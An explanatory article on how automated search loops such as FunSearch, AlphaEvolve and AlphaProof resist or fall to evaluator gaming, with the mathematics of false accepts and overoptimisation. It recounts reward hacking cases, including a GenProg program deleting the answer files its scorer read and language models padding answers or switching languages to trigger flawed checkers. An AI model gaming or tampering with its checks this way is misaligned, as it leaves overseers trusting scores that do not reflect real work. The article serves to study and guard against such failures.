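# Evaluators that resisted gaming: program search, proof checkers and what carries over to open-ended agent tasks

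## What is an automated optimisation loop, and what counts as gaming its evaluator?

In an automated optimisation loop, a computer repeatedly proposes candidate solutions to a problem, scores them without human help, and uses the scores to produce better ones. Engineers have run such loops for decades, for example to design lenses or repair software. In the best-known recent ones, a language model writes the candidates and an ordinary program checks them. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve look for mathematical constructions and faster algorithms this way. Other AI systems look for proofs in the language of Lean, a program that checks formal mathematics. Such a loop can run for days with very little supervision, so the value of its results depends almost entirely on the check. Sometimes a candidate gets a high score without solving the problem, which is called gaming the evaluator.

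### One round of the loop

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain the idea with a puzzle about graphs, which are sets of points with edges between some of them. The goal is to draw as many edges as possible between 50 points without making a triangle or a closed circuit of four edges. The traditional method starts from a random graph, adds or removes one edge at a time, and keeps the changes that raise the score, which is the number of edges minus a penalty for any triangle or four-edge circuit.

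FunSearch and AlphaEvolve leave the graph alone and change a program that generates it. A round goes like this:

1. The proposer, here a language model, receives some of the best programs so far in its prompt and writes a new variant.
2. The evaluator runs the new program, takes the graph that comes out, counts its edges and looks for forbidden shapes.
3. The program goes into a database with its score, and the high scorers in the database supply the prompts for later rounds.

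The optimal answer to this puzzle is the Hoffman–Singleton graph, which has 175 edges, seven at every point. A list of these edges is long and looks like noise, but a short program can generate it. A large part of the case for searching among programs is that many of the objects mathematicians care about have short descriptions as code, unlike most of the mediocre graphs where an edge-by-edge search gets stuck.

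The language model in this loop generates varied candidates but doesn't guarantee that any of them are correct. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, where they write that the evaluator "guards against confabulations and incorrect ideas". They chose a fast model over a better one because they wanted to draw about a million samples and could discard most of them.

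### Selecting candidates and training the proposer

In the graph example, the loop uses scores only to select candidates. FunSearch does the same. Its language model doesn't change during the search, so all the progress is in the stored programs. AlphaEvolve also improves its candidates by selection.

A loop can also use the scores to train the proposer. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, in which a neural network suggests proof steps and Lean checks them. Each attempt ends in a proof, a disproof or a timeout. Reinforcement learning then uses these outcomes to update the network, making rewarded behaviour more likely. As training went on, AlphaProof needed far less search to solve the same share of problems.

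The two uses differ most when the evaluator makes a mistake. If the loop only selects programs, someone can delete a worthless high-scoring program and its descendants from the database, repair the evaluator and start again. If the loop trains the proposer, the mistake has already changed it, and the damage may spread to other problems. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), cites recent evidence that training on seemingly harmless shortcuts can produce a general habit of exploiting evaluators, including on tasks that were not part of the training.

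### Gaming

To game an evaluator is to get a high score or an acceptance without achieving what the evaluator's author wanted to measure. Researchers have several names for this. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term in its title as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Reinforcement learning researchers mostly say "reward hacking". None of these terms requires intent, so a random change to a line of code can game a test just as a language model can.

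Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares a proxy reward, which the system optimises, with the true reward, which its designer cares about. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, can expect to collect. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

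J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy can be gamed if some change raises the proxy score but makes the true outcome worse. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy gives a point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two scores 0, though the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe, because it never scores one set of clean rooms above another that the owner prefers.

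Safe proxies of that sort are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the policies may include any random mixture of actions, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant. They acknowledge that their definition is strict, because a single reversal in the rankings makes a pair hackable even if no realistic search would ever reach it. We can therefore learn little from the theorem about how often gaming happens, but it does show where to look for protection. A good mathematical evaluator is designed to produce identical rankings, the case Skalse and colleagues set aside as "relatively uninteresting". For example, someone who wants a graph with many edges and no forbidden shapes can count the edges and check for the shapes.

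### Soundness and completeness

Many evaluators return a pass-or-fail verdict instead of a number. A false accept is a candidate that passes without meeting the stated requirement. An evaluator is sound if it never produces a false accept, and complete if it never rejects a candidate that meets the requirement.

An evaluator can be sound or complete without being both. FunSearch discards every program that exceeds a limit on time or memory, including any that would have produced a record given another hour, so its evaluator is incomplete but can still be sound. Many everyday checks are complete but not sound. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deals with checks where a failure is reliable evidence of an error, but a pass means only that the check found none of the errors it was designed to look for. Software tests are usually like this. If the tests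 themselves are right, every correct program passes, but so do some broken ones. Asking a language model to look for errors is a weaker check still, because it can also reject valid solutions.

Soundness is relative to a stated requirement. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to search for a formula that ranks singularities, which are points where a geometric shape fails to be smooth. The evaluator simulated a procedure on a finite list of singularities and scored each formula by the result. A check like that can be sound if the formula only has to work on the list, but if it has to work on every singularity, some false formulas might pass.

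### Three places where an acceptance can mislead

Someone with a purpose chooses a requirement that should serve it, writes the requirement down, and has code check whether a result meets it. An acceptance can mislead at three points: the requirement may not serve the purpose, the written version may not capture the requirement, or the code may not check the written version correctly.

- The evaluator's code has a bug. When Robert Feldt evolved controllers for braking aircraft on a carrier deck in 1997, some of them produced a force too large for the simulator's number format; it rolled over to zero and earned a perfect score, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018).
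- The code is right, but the written requirement is not the intended one. A test for a sorting program asked whether the output was in order, and a program that always returned an empty list passed.
- The requirement is as intended, but it serves the real purpose badly. Researchers rewarded an agent for points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it circled in a lagoon hitting the same three targets instead of finishing the race, a case Dharna, Lu and colleagues retell in *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

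Each failure needs a different repair. Feldt's simulator needed better arithmetic. The sorting test computed exactly what its author had written, so debugging would not have helped. It needed another clause, such as a requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. In the boat example, the researchers intentionally rewarded the game's own score, and the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. But they had assumed that a high score would go along with finishing the course.

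A sound evaluator rules out only failures caused by bugs in the evaluator itself. In theorem proving, too, a flawless checker can accept a correct proof of a statement that differs from the intended one, or of the intended statement when the theorem turns out to be useless for the task.

The boundaries are not always sharp. The CoastRunners case belongs under purpose because the researchers knowingly chose the game's score and the code reported it correctly, but one could also say that they wanted the boat to finish and wrote down the wrong thing. Dharna and colleagues add that with no lagoon, or with slightly different targets, the agent would probably never have learned to go in circles. Whether a requirement serves its purpose can therefore depend on details of the environment that nobody considered part of the scoring.

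### Cases from before language models

People in evolutionary computing already knew nearly all of this. They keep a population of programs or designs, copy the best ones with random changes, and repeat. They call the evaluator the fitness function. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes from the field, many of which had previously circulated only by word of mouth.

Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first measured the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall, motionless towers. He then changed the measure to the distance between the ground and whichever block had started out lowest. This ruled out the towers, and scores improved almost tenfold, but the winners still didn't jump. They were long poles with heavy heads, and they kicked off and toppled over so that the foot swung up into the air.

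In an experiment with GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After some generations many programs suddenly had perfect scores, though they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the scoring code gave every program full marks when the files were missing. This bug in the evaluator was harmless until a candidate could delete the evaluator's files. The literature calls corruption of the scoring process reward tampering, and Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking.

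GenProg's users eventually got properly repaired programs after changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour. Fixing the evaluator did not always work. Physicists searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon got a solution that put every atom at the same point in space. They patched their model, got a second solution that broke a different physical law, and ended the collaboration.

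### The loops that held up

Despite that history, FunSearch drew a million programs from an error-prone language model without returning mostly exploits. It worked on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in an n-dimensional grid, three positions to a side, with no three points on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Anyone can check this without trusting the search. Each of the 130,816 pairs of points has a single point that would complete a line, and the check is to compute that point and confirm that it is not in the set. AlphaProof trained on millions of formal statements and solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The puzzle is why these loops gave lasting results when a few generations of evolution were enough to defeat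 a sorting test.

Resistance to gaming is a matter of degree. Georgiev and colleagues report improved constructions on several problems, but they also describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited leaky checks. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments and found that reward hacking was a frequent failure. The mathematicians often watched a trial run, changed the set-up and started over, and several published papers on what they eventually found. Lean has a stronger record, but in 2026 AI systems found bugs in its checker too. Some evaluators earned their good reputations only after a search had exploited a flaw in an earlier version and someone had repaired it.

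## Why does a long search need an evaluator with almost no false accepts?

Most of the candidates a long search produces are worthless. Even an evaluator that rarely accepts a bad candidate has many chances to do so over a run as long as FunSearch's. Similarly, when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease, most positive results can come from people who don't have it.

### The arithmetic of rare successes

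Suppose that a share p of the candidates is good, that the evaluator passes all of those, and that it passes each bad candidate with probability f. Out of N candidates, about Np are true accepts and about Nf(1 − p) are false ones. The false share of acceptances is therefore

f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + p).

If one candidate in a million is good (p) and the evaluator accepts one bad candidate in 10,000 (f), then in a million candidates it accepts about 100 bad ones along with the one good one. About 99% of its acceptances are false, even though it judges 99.99% of candidates correctly. A longer run doesn't lower that share, because true and false accepts both grow in proportion to the number of candidates, N.

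Often nobody knows p. It may even be zero, for example when a loop searches for a proof of a false statement, and then every acceptance is a false one. In that case, the chance that the evaluator passes anything at all is a more useful measure. If its errors on N bad candidates are independent, the chance of at least one false accept is 1 − (1 − f)^N.

| f | False share of acceptances, if p is one in a million | Chance of at least one false accept among a million bad candidates |
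|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 50% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

So the false accept rate f has to be well below 1/N, where N is the number of attempts. Short searches can tolerate a much higher f than long ones. Iyengar (2026) proved in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that false accepts lower the chance of getting a correct answer by at most N times f. With f at one in 10,000, that is at most a tenth of a percentage point over ten attempts, but the same evaluator is nearly useless over a million.

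### Resampling until the tests pass

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested whether a weak language model could match a strong one by trying again until its program passed the tests. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises, and drew at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. The exercises' original tests served as the evaluator, and a much larger set of hidden tests determined whether the programs it accepted were correct.

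Programs from weaker models passed the original tests and then failed the hidden ones more often than programs from stronger models. For some of the weaker models, even the accepted programs were right less often than a first attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could bring those models up to GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues also found that when the penalty for accepting a wrong program was four times the benefit of accepting a right one, the best policy was to stop after at most five attempts, even ignoring the compute used to generate them.

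The share of accepted answers that were false also rose with the number of attempts. Each attempt is independent, but easy exercises drop out early and leave the ones with a small p, the chance that an attempt is correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the false share as f(1 − p) divided by the overall pass rate, where f is the chance that the evaluator passes a wrong answer. If f is 1 in 100 and only one answer in 50 passes on some problem, about half of the answers that pass are wrong. When human experts re-marked accepted answers in that study, they found more false ones on problems that had needed more attempts.

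The false accepts that Stroebl and colleagues inspected were ordinary bugs and did not involve learning from the tests. For example, one program turned decimals into whole numbers and passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

### Picking the highest score

Many evaluators return a number, and the loop keeps the candidate with the highest one. Suppose that each score is the candidate's true value plus a Gaussian (bell-curve) error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The winner will tend to be a candidate with a lucky error. Let M be the largest of the N errors. For any t > 0,

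exp(t·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)] ≤ N·exp(t²s²/2).

The left-hand step holds because the exponential function is convex, and the right-hand step because the largest of N positive terms can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + ts²/2. The bound is tightest at t = √(2 ln N)/s, where it becomes

E[M] ≤ s√(2 ln N).

That is about 3.7s for a thousand candidates and 5.3s for a million. If timing a program has an error of 1%, the apparent winner among a million equally fast programs will look up to about 5% faster than it is. This is easy to correct by timing the winner again, because the new measurement has a new error. Measuring again doesn't correct a bug in the scoring code, which gives the same wrong answer every time. The error from a bug also need not follow a bell curve. For example, the overflow in Feldt's braking simulator turned a terrible score into a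 perfect one.

If errors were only random noise of this kind, searching harder would waste effort but wouldn't make the result worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) worked out the case where true values and errors are independent and both Gaussian. For each point a candidate's score rises, its expected true value rises by the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores. If true values and errors have equal variance, the expected gain in true value is half the gain in score.

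Their experiments had worse results than that. They studied reward models, neural networks that learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human labels are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then either picked the answer the proxy scored highest, out of as many as 60,000, or used the proxy's scores for reinforcement learning. As the optimisation went on, the large model's scores for the resulting answers first rose and then fell.

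For picking the best of n answers, the true score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selection has moved from the original model's typical answers (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows roughly like ln n). The peak is at d = α/2β, and beyond it more search makes the answers worse. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues mainly blamed the decline on answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in training, for instance, a proxy may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

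Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the study with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the people. They asked how much the training data limits the search, and found that the achievable gain grows roughly like

√(min(ln M, K)),

where M is now the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the divergence the search may use. Since picking the best of N answers uses a K of about ln N, M has to grow roughly in proportion to N. By this formula, a search a thousand times longer needs an evaluator with about a thousand times as much training data, or the extra search is wasted.

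### Searches that learn from their scores

The calculations for accepts and for scores both assume that errors are scattered at random among the candidates. That is too optimistic for a loop that learns. Once a bug in the evaluator lets a program into FunSearch's database, the language model may write variations on it that trigger the same bug. Training the proposer on the scores has a similar effect. In either case, f can rise during the run, and a measurement from before the run won't show this.

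In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models to add and subtract decimals, using checkers with deliberate errors. One checker accepted any wrong answer within a fixed relative distance of the right one. By about step 50 of training, it was accepting nearly all of the models' wrong answers. Almost every attempt then earned the reward, so the reward gave the models nothing more to learn from, and accuracy stalled below the level reached with a correct checker.

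Another version of the checker passed any answer containing the word "python". The model began writing Python-like code with an invented output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker. When the required word was "Certainly", the model opened its answers with it and kept doing mostly correct arithmetic, so training stalled but didn't collapse. The starting value of f predicted these outcomes poorly. When Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance, so that the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, f started lower but the outcome was worse.

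Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that how often a checker errs matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the error. In one experiment they describe, leaky programming tests inflated the training reward, but false accepts did not increase over 800 steps and accuracy on held-out problems didn't fall. A model can also be too weak to find an exploit. I expect this protection to shrink as models improve, and fixed test suites provide some evidence. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. A stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, but the wrong ones are harder to catch, which fits with what Stroebl and colleagues found.

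Random errors do much less damage in training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write code with random errors in up to 20% of its rewards. Its performance fell by about one percentage point or less, though they warn that their confidence intervals allow larger losses. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, concluded that errors do more harm, but they used wrong answers written by language models as the answer key, and those errors are far from random.

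Training averages over many thousands of verdicts, so random mistakes partly cancel. But a search for new mathematics that reports its best candidate depends on the verdict about that one candidate, so these results don't show that an f of 20% would be acceptable there.

### Why false rejects do less harm

If an evaluator wrongly rejects a share r of the good candidates, the loop needs 1/(1 − r) times as many candidates to find one that passes. Rejecting nine good candidates in ten makes the search about ten times longer, but everything that passes is still good as long as the evaluator has no false accepts. A false accept puts a bad candidate among the results and may also steer the rest of the search.

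False rejects raise the false share when f is above zero, because they reduce the true-accept term in its formula from p to p(1 − r). With p at one in a million and f at one in 100 million, rejecting nine in ten good candidates raises the false share from 1% to about 9%. More sampling can't help if the evaluator rejects every correct solution to a problem. Stroebl and colleagues mentioned this possibility but were unsure whether it arises in practice.

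*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compared false rejects and false accepts directly in training. Its theory predicts that learning goes in the right direction as long as the checker passes good answers more often than bad ones. The experiments set the difference between these two pass rates to 0.3 in two ways. A small model that solved about 12.8% of Python problems before training reached 16.0% when the checker rejected 70% of correct programs at random, and 14.6% when the checker instead passed 70% of incorrect ones. With no checker errors, it reached 20.8%. The gap of 1.4 points between the two kinds of error is modest, but the errors were random, so the model could not learn to exploit them.

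Even systematic false rejects mostly delayed learning in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. When a checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to do its sums in Chinese, and another filled its answers with repeated English words until the language detector no longer recognised them as English. Both models kept improving at arithmetic.

### What a second checker adds

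Requiring candidates to pass two checkers lowers f. If each checker passes one bad candidate in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both pass the same bad candidate once in 100 million. In the example with one good candidate in a million, the false share falls from 99% to 1%. Using two checkers also causes more false rejects, but for a long search the benefit far outweighs this loss. If each checker passes 90% of good candidates and these errors are also independent, together they pass 81%.

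A second checker helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first's. If one in ten of the bad candidates that fool the first checker also fools the second, about 91% of accepted candidates are still bad. If half of them fool both, the share is 98%. A second checker adds little when it makes the same mistakes as the first, especially if the proposer has learned to exploit them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence there is among language models. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time instead of the 99.99% that independence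 predicts. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With φ at 0.39, nine judges provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could provide more than about 2.6 would. Kohli deliberately included sentence pairs on which people disagree, so these figures may overstate the problem for questions with clear answers. But judges also share errors in mathematics. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to competition problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of a single call, raised the share of wrong answers that passed from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same procedure cut that share by a quarter. Ordinary programs can share errors too, and even separately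 written checkers for Lean proofs have had bugs in common.

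## How do FunSearch and AlphaEvolve score a candidate?

FunSearch's best-known results can be checked using only whole-number arithmetic. Users supply the scoring code and a fixed program called the skeleton, and the language model rewrites only one function inside the skeleton, up to 10 or 20 lines long.

### A FunSearch cycle on the cap set problem

In the cap set problem, the points are vectors whose entries are 0, 1 or 2. Three different points lie on a line exactly when they sum to zero modulo 3, meaning that the total in every position is divisible by 3. A set is valid if no three of its members do this. Take (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) in two dimensions. There are four ways to choose three of them:

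- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,0) = (1,1)
- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,1) = (1,2)
- (0,0) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,1)
- (0,1) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,2)

None of these sums is zero modulo 3, so the set is valid. Adding (2,2) would make it invalid, because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), which is (0,0) modulo 3.

FunSearch's skeleton for this problem is a greedy algorithm. It starts with an empty set and keeps adding the vector with the highest priority, skipping any that would complete a line. The model writes only the priority function, which takes a vector and returns a number.

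Each round follows the same pattern as the graph example. In the version Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe, the prompt contains two stored priority functions, labelled version 0 and version 1, with the better one second. It ends with an empty version 2 for the model to fill in. The evaluator inserts the new function into the skeleton and runs the program. If the program stays within its limits and produces valid output, its score is the size of the set it builds. Otherwise the evaluator discards it.

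The database keeps several separate populations, called islands. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from a good program on a surviving island. This keeps the search from getting stuck on one idea. If the evaluator could be gamed, these restarts would also copy an exploit from island to island.

A bad priority function can make the skeleton build a small set but not an invalid one, because the skeleton skips any vector that would complete a line. Generated code could still get around this by tampering with the skeleton's variables or files, so engineers usually run such code in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the machine. The final result can be verified without relying on the sandbox, because a separate program can check FunSearch's set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions pair by pair.

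Only four of 140 runs found a set of that size. The low success rate did no harm, because the other runs returned sets that were clearly too small to be records.

The same group also used finite checks to prove a result about how cap sets grow with dimension. The largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly like Cⁿ, and mathematicians want to know C. An admissible set is a finite list of vectors that specifies how to combine small cap sets into large ones. An existing theorem turns each admissible set into a lower bound on C, so the evaluator only had to check the vectors. FunSearch's first result raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program and noticed that it treated the coordinates in symmetric groups of three. They searched only for sets with that kind of symmetry and raised the bound to 2.2202, still far below the best upper bound of 2.756.

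Romera-Paredes and colleagues caution that FunSearch works best when the score rises gradually with progress. They considered theorem proving outside its scope because it was unclear how to score a partly successful proof.

### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system needs thousands of samples from the language model, where FunSearch needed millions. Its users can therefore spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. To avoid wasting that time, they can arrange the tests in stages, so that a candidate moves on to harder tests only if it does well on easier ones.

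The evaluator can return several scores. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improved results even when they cared about only one score, perhaps because programs that do well in different ways give the model more varied examples. Users can also ask another language model to grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity, but these grades are opinions and can't replace a check of correctness.

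For most mathematical problems, Georgiev and colleagues used what they call search mode, in which the evolved program is a heuristic that searches for good constructions. The evaluator gives it the best construction found so far and a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on it. The program's score is the score of the best construction it finds. A call to a language model is slow, but each one can produce a heuristic that tries millions of constructions.

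In search mode, the heuristic's quality doesn't affect whether the result is correct. The heuristic can be badly written or work for reasons nobody understands, as long as the object it finds passes the check. But the scoring code has to withstand far more attempts than the number of language-model calls suggests. A thousand heuristics that each try a million constructions make a billion attempts, and the heuristics are built to push the score up. The search is likely to find even a tiny flaw in the scoring code, and AlphaEvolve did find some.

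Georgiev and colleagues also tried a generaliser mode, in which the program must produce a construction for any size n. The evaluator can test only some values of n, so a high score is evidence that the construction works for every n but doesn't prove it. For one problem, about small sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a promising general construction. Google's Deep Think system then wrote a proof that it works, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean.

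### Checking a matrix multiplication scheme

A finite calculation can check whether a scheme for multiplying matrices works for all of its infinitely many possible inputs. The ordinary method for two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 49. Additions matter less because each "number" in a large matrix can be a whole block of entries, and adding blocks takes much less computation than multiplying them.

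The top-left entry of a 2-by-2 product should be a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. Strassen's scheme computes it as m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, where

- m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

Multiplying out the brackets gives twelve terms. Ten cancel in pairs, leaving the two that the entry should contain. The other three entries can be checked the same way.

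Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, write such a scheme as three tables of numbers. L and R determine which entries of the two input matrices go into each product, and P determines how to combine the products into the output. If we number the 16 entries of each matrix, the coefficient of aᵢbⱼ in the output entry cₖ is

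Σₛ PₖₛLₛᵢRₛⱼ,

where s runs over the products. There are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 such sums. Exactly 64 of them have to equal 1 and the others have to equal 0. If they all do, the scheme is correct for every pair of matrices, because two expressions with the same coefficients agree whatever numbers we put in. Testing on random matrices could not give that guarantee so directly.

The calculation is exact only if the table entries are exact. AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search by gradual numerical adjustment, and these tend to end up with entries like 0.4998. The evaluator therefore rounded every entry to the nearest integer or half-integer. Accepting small errors would have been risky because, for some matrix sizes, known approximate schemes come arbitrarily close to the right answer with fewer multiplications than any known exact scheme.

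With this set-up, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues note that older methods also used fewer than 49, but those methods can't be applied recursively to larger matrices. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had reached 47, but only for arithmetic modulo 2.

Others soon improved on the result without changing the exact check. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers, with a scheme that works in any number system that allows division by 2. In October 2026 Dumas and colleagues cut the scheme's additions and other fast operations from 315 to 204.

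### From exact checks to measurements

Most of AlphaEvolve's engineering uses at Google had weaker evaluators. Novikov and colleagues describe four, which the table lists after the matrix schemes.

| Use | What keeps the result valid | What the score measures | Further checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication schemes | Exact comparison of coefficients | Number of multiplications | Anyone can repeat the comparison |
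| Data-centre scheduling | The program only ranks machines that can already run the job | Simulated use of capacity on past workloads | Recent workloads kept out of the search, then measurements in the data centres |
| Dividing up matrix multiplications in AI training | The program changes how to split the work but not the mathematics | Running time on real chips | Input sizes kept out of the search |
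| Low-level code for running AI models | Comparison with the original code on random inputs | Running time | Experts confirmed the final version for all inputs |
| A circuit in an AI chip | Hardware verification | Area and power consumption | Chip designers validated the change |

For scheduling and dividing up matrix multiplications, the engineers designed the task so that a bad candidate could waste resources but not give a wrong answer. FunSearch's greedy skeleton provides the same protection. An error in the simulator or the timing then reduces efficiency, which engineers can detect by measuring again. Google deployed the scheduling rule across its data centres, where it recovers 0.7% of computing capacity on average. The better way of dividing up matrix multiplications made that step 23% faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

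Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already applied FunSearch to a simpler version of the scheduling problem, in which items arrive one at a time and must be packed into as few bins as possible. A program can count the bins exactly, but only for the lists of items it is given. They therefore evolved their rule on one collection of lists and tested it on others. On the test set with the longest lists in one standard benchmark, the rule used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94% for a common rule called best fit. This showed that the rule had not merely adapted to the lists it evolved on, though another rule could still do better on very different lists.

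The low-level code was riskier to score because a program that agrees with the original on random inputs may still fail on a rare one, and a fast but wrong version would score well. AlphaEvolve sped up a central step in language models by 32%, but the researchers relied on human experts to establish that the final code was correct for every input. For the circuit, AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits. Other design tools later found the same change independently, which is good evidence that it was sound but makes the contribution look smaller.

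Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a company progress report, lists newer uses further from exact mathematics. AlphaEvolve improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It also raised the share of power-grid problems for which a neural network finds a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. A program can test whether a grid solution satisfies the problem's equations, but the accuracy of a DNA model depends on how well the test data represent future samples.

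### Evolving a faster checker

An exact check can be too slow to run thousands of times. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) faced this problem in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, where they used AlphaEvolve in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. One of their problems, MAX-4-CUT, is to divide a graph's points into four groups so that as many edges as possible join points in different groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, so almost all computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can do it in general. The researchers wanted to know how close to the best division a fast algorithm can get.

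Their proofs use gadgets, small graphs that translate a problem known to be hard into the new one. The known problem consists of equations such as x + y + z = 1 modulo k, where k is the number of groups, and the proof replaces each equation with a gadget. Some division cuts a share c of the gadget's edges if the values satisfy the equation, but no division cuts more than a smaller share s if they don't. An algorithm that always came closer to the optimum than s/c could therefore tell apart cases known to be hard to distinguish. With three groups, the gadgets AlphaEvolve found have c = 57/62 and s = 55/62, so s/c = 55/57, or about 0.965.

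The researchers used the gadget for four groups to prove that coming within a factor of 0.987 of the optimum is NP-hard, improving on the previous record of 0.9883. This gadget has 19 points, so a direct check has to consider about 4¹⁹ divisions, or 275 billion. The researchers therefore had AlphaEvolve evolve the checking code as well, and they scored that code by the size of the largest graphs it could solve in an average of one second.

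A checker that gives wrong answers can easily be faster than a correct one, and Nagda and colleagues call guarding against such checkers their biggest challenge. They compared each new checker's answers with known ones on varied artificial graphs and had a separate language model look for mistakes in the code. Each test alone let incorrect checkers through, but the two together were enough, judging by human inspection. For the larger graphs, the direct method was too slow, so the "known" answers came from earlier evolved checkers.

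The evolved checker took on the order of a second for each graph with 19 points, about 10,000 times faster than the direct check. The direct check would therefore take roughly three hours per graph, which is too slow for a long search but practical at the end. Nagda and colleagues ran it on the final gadgets, so their theorems don't depend on the evolved code. A bug in that code might have made the search waste time on bad gadgets or miss a good one, but the direct check would have caught the error before it led to a false theorem.

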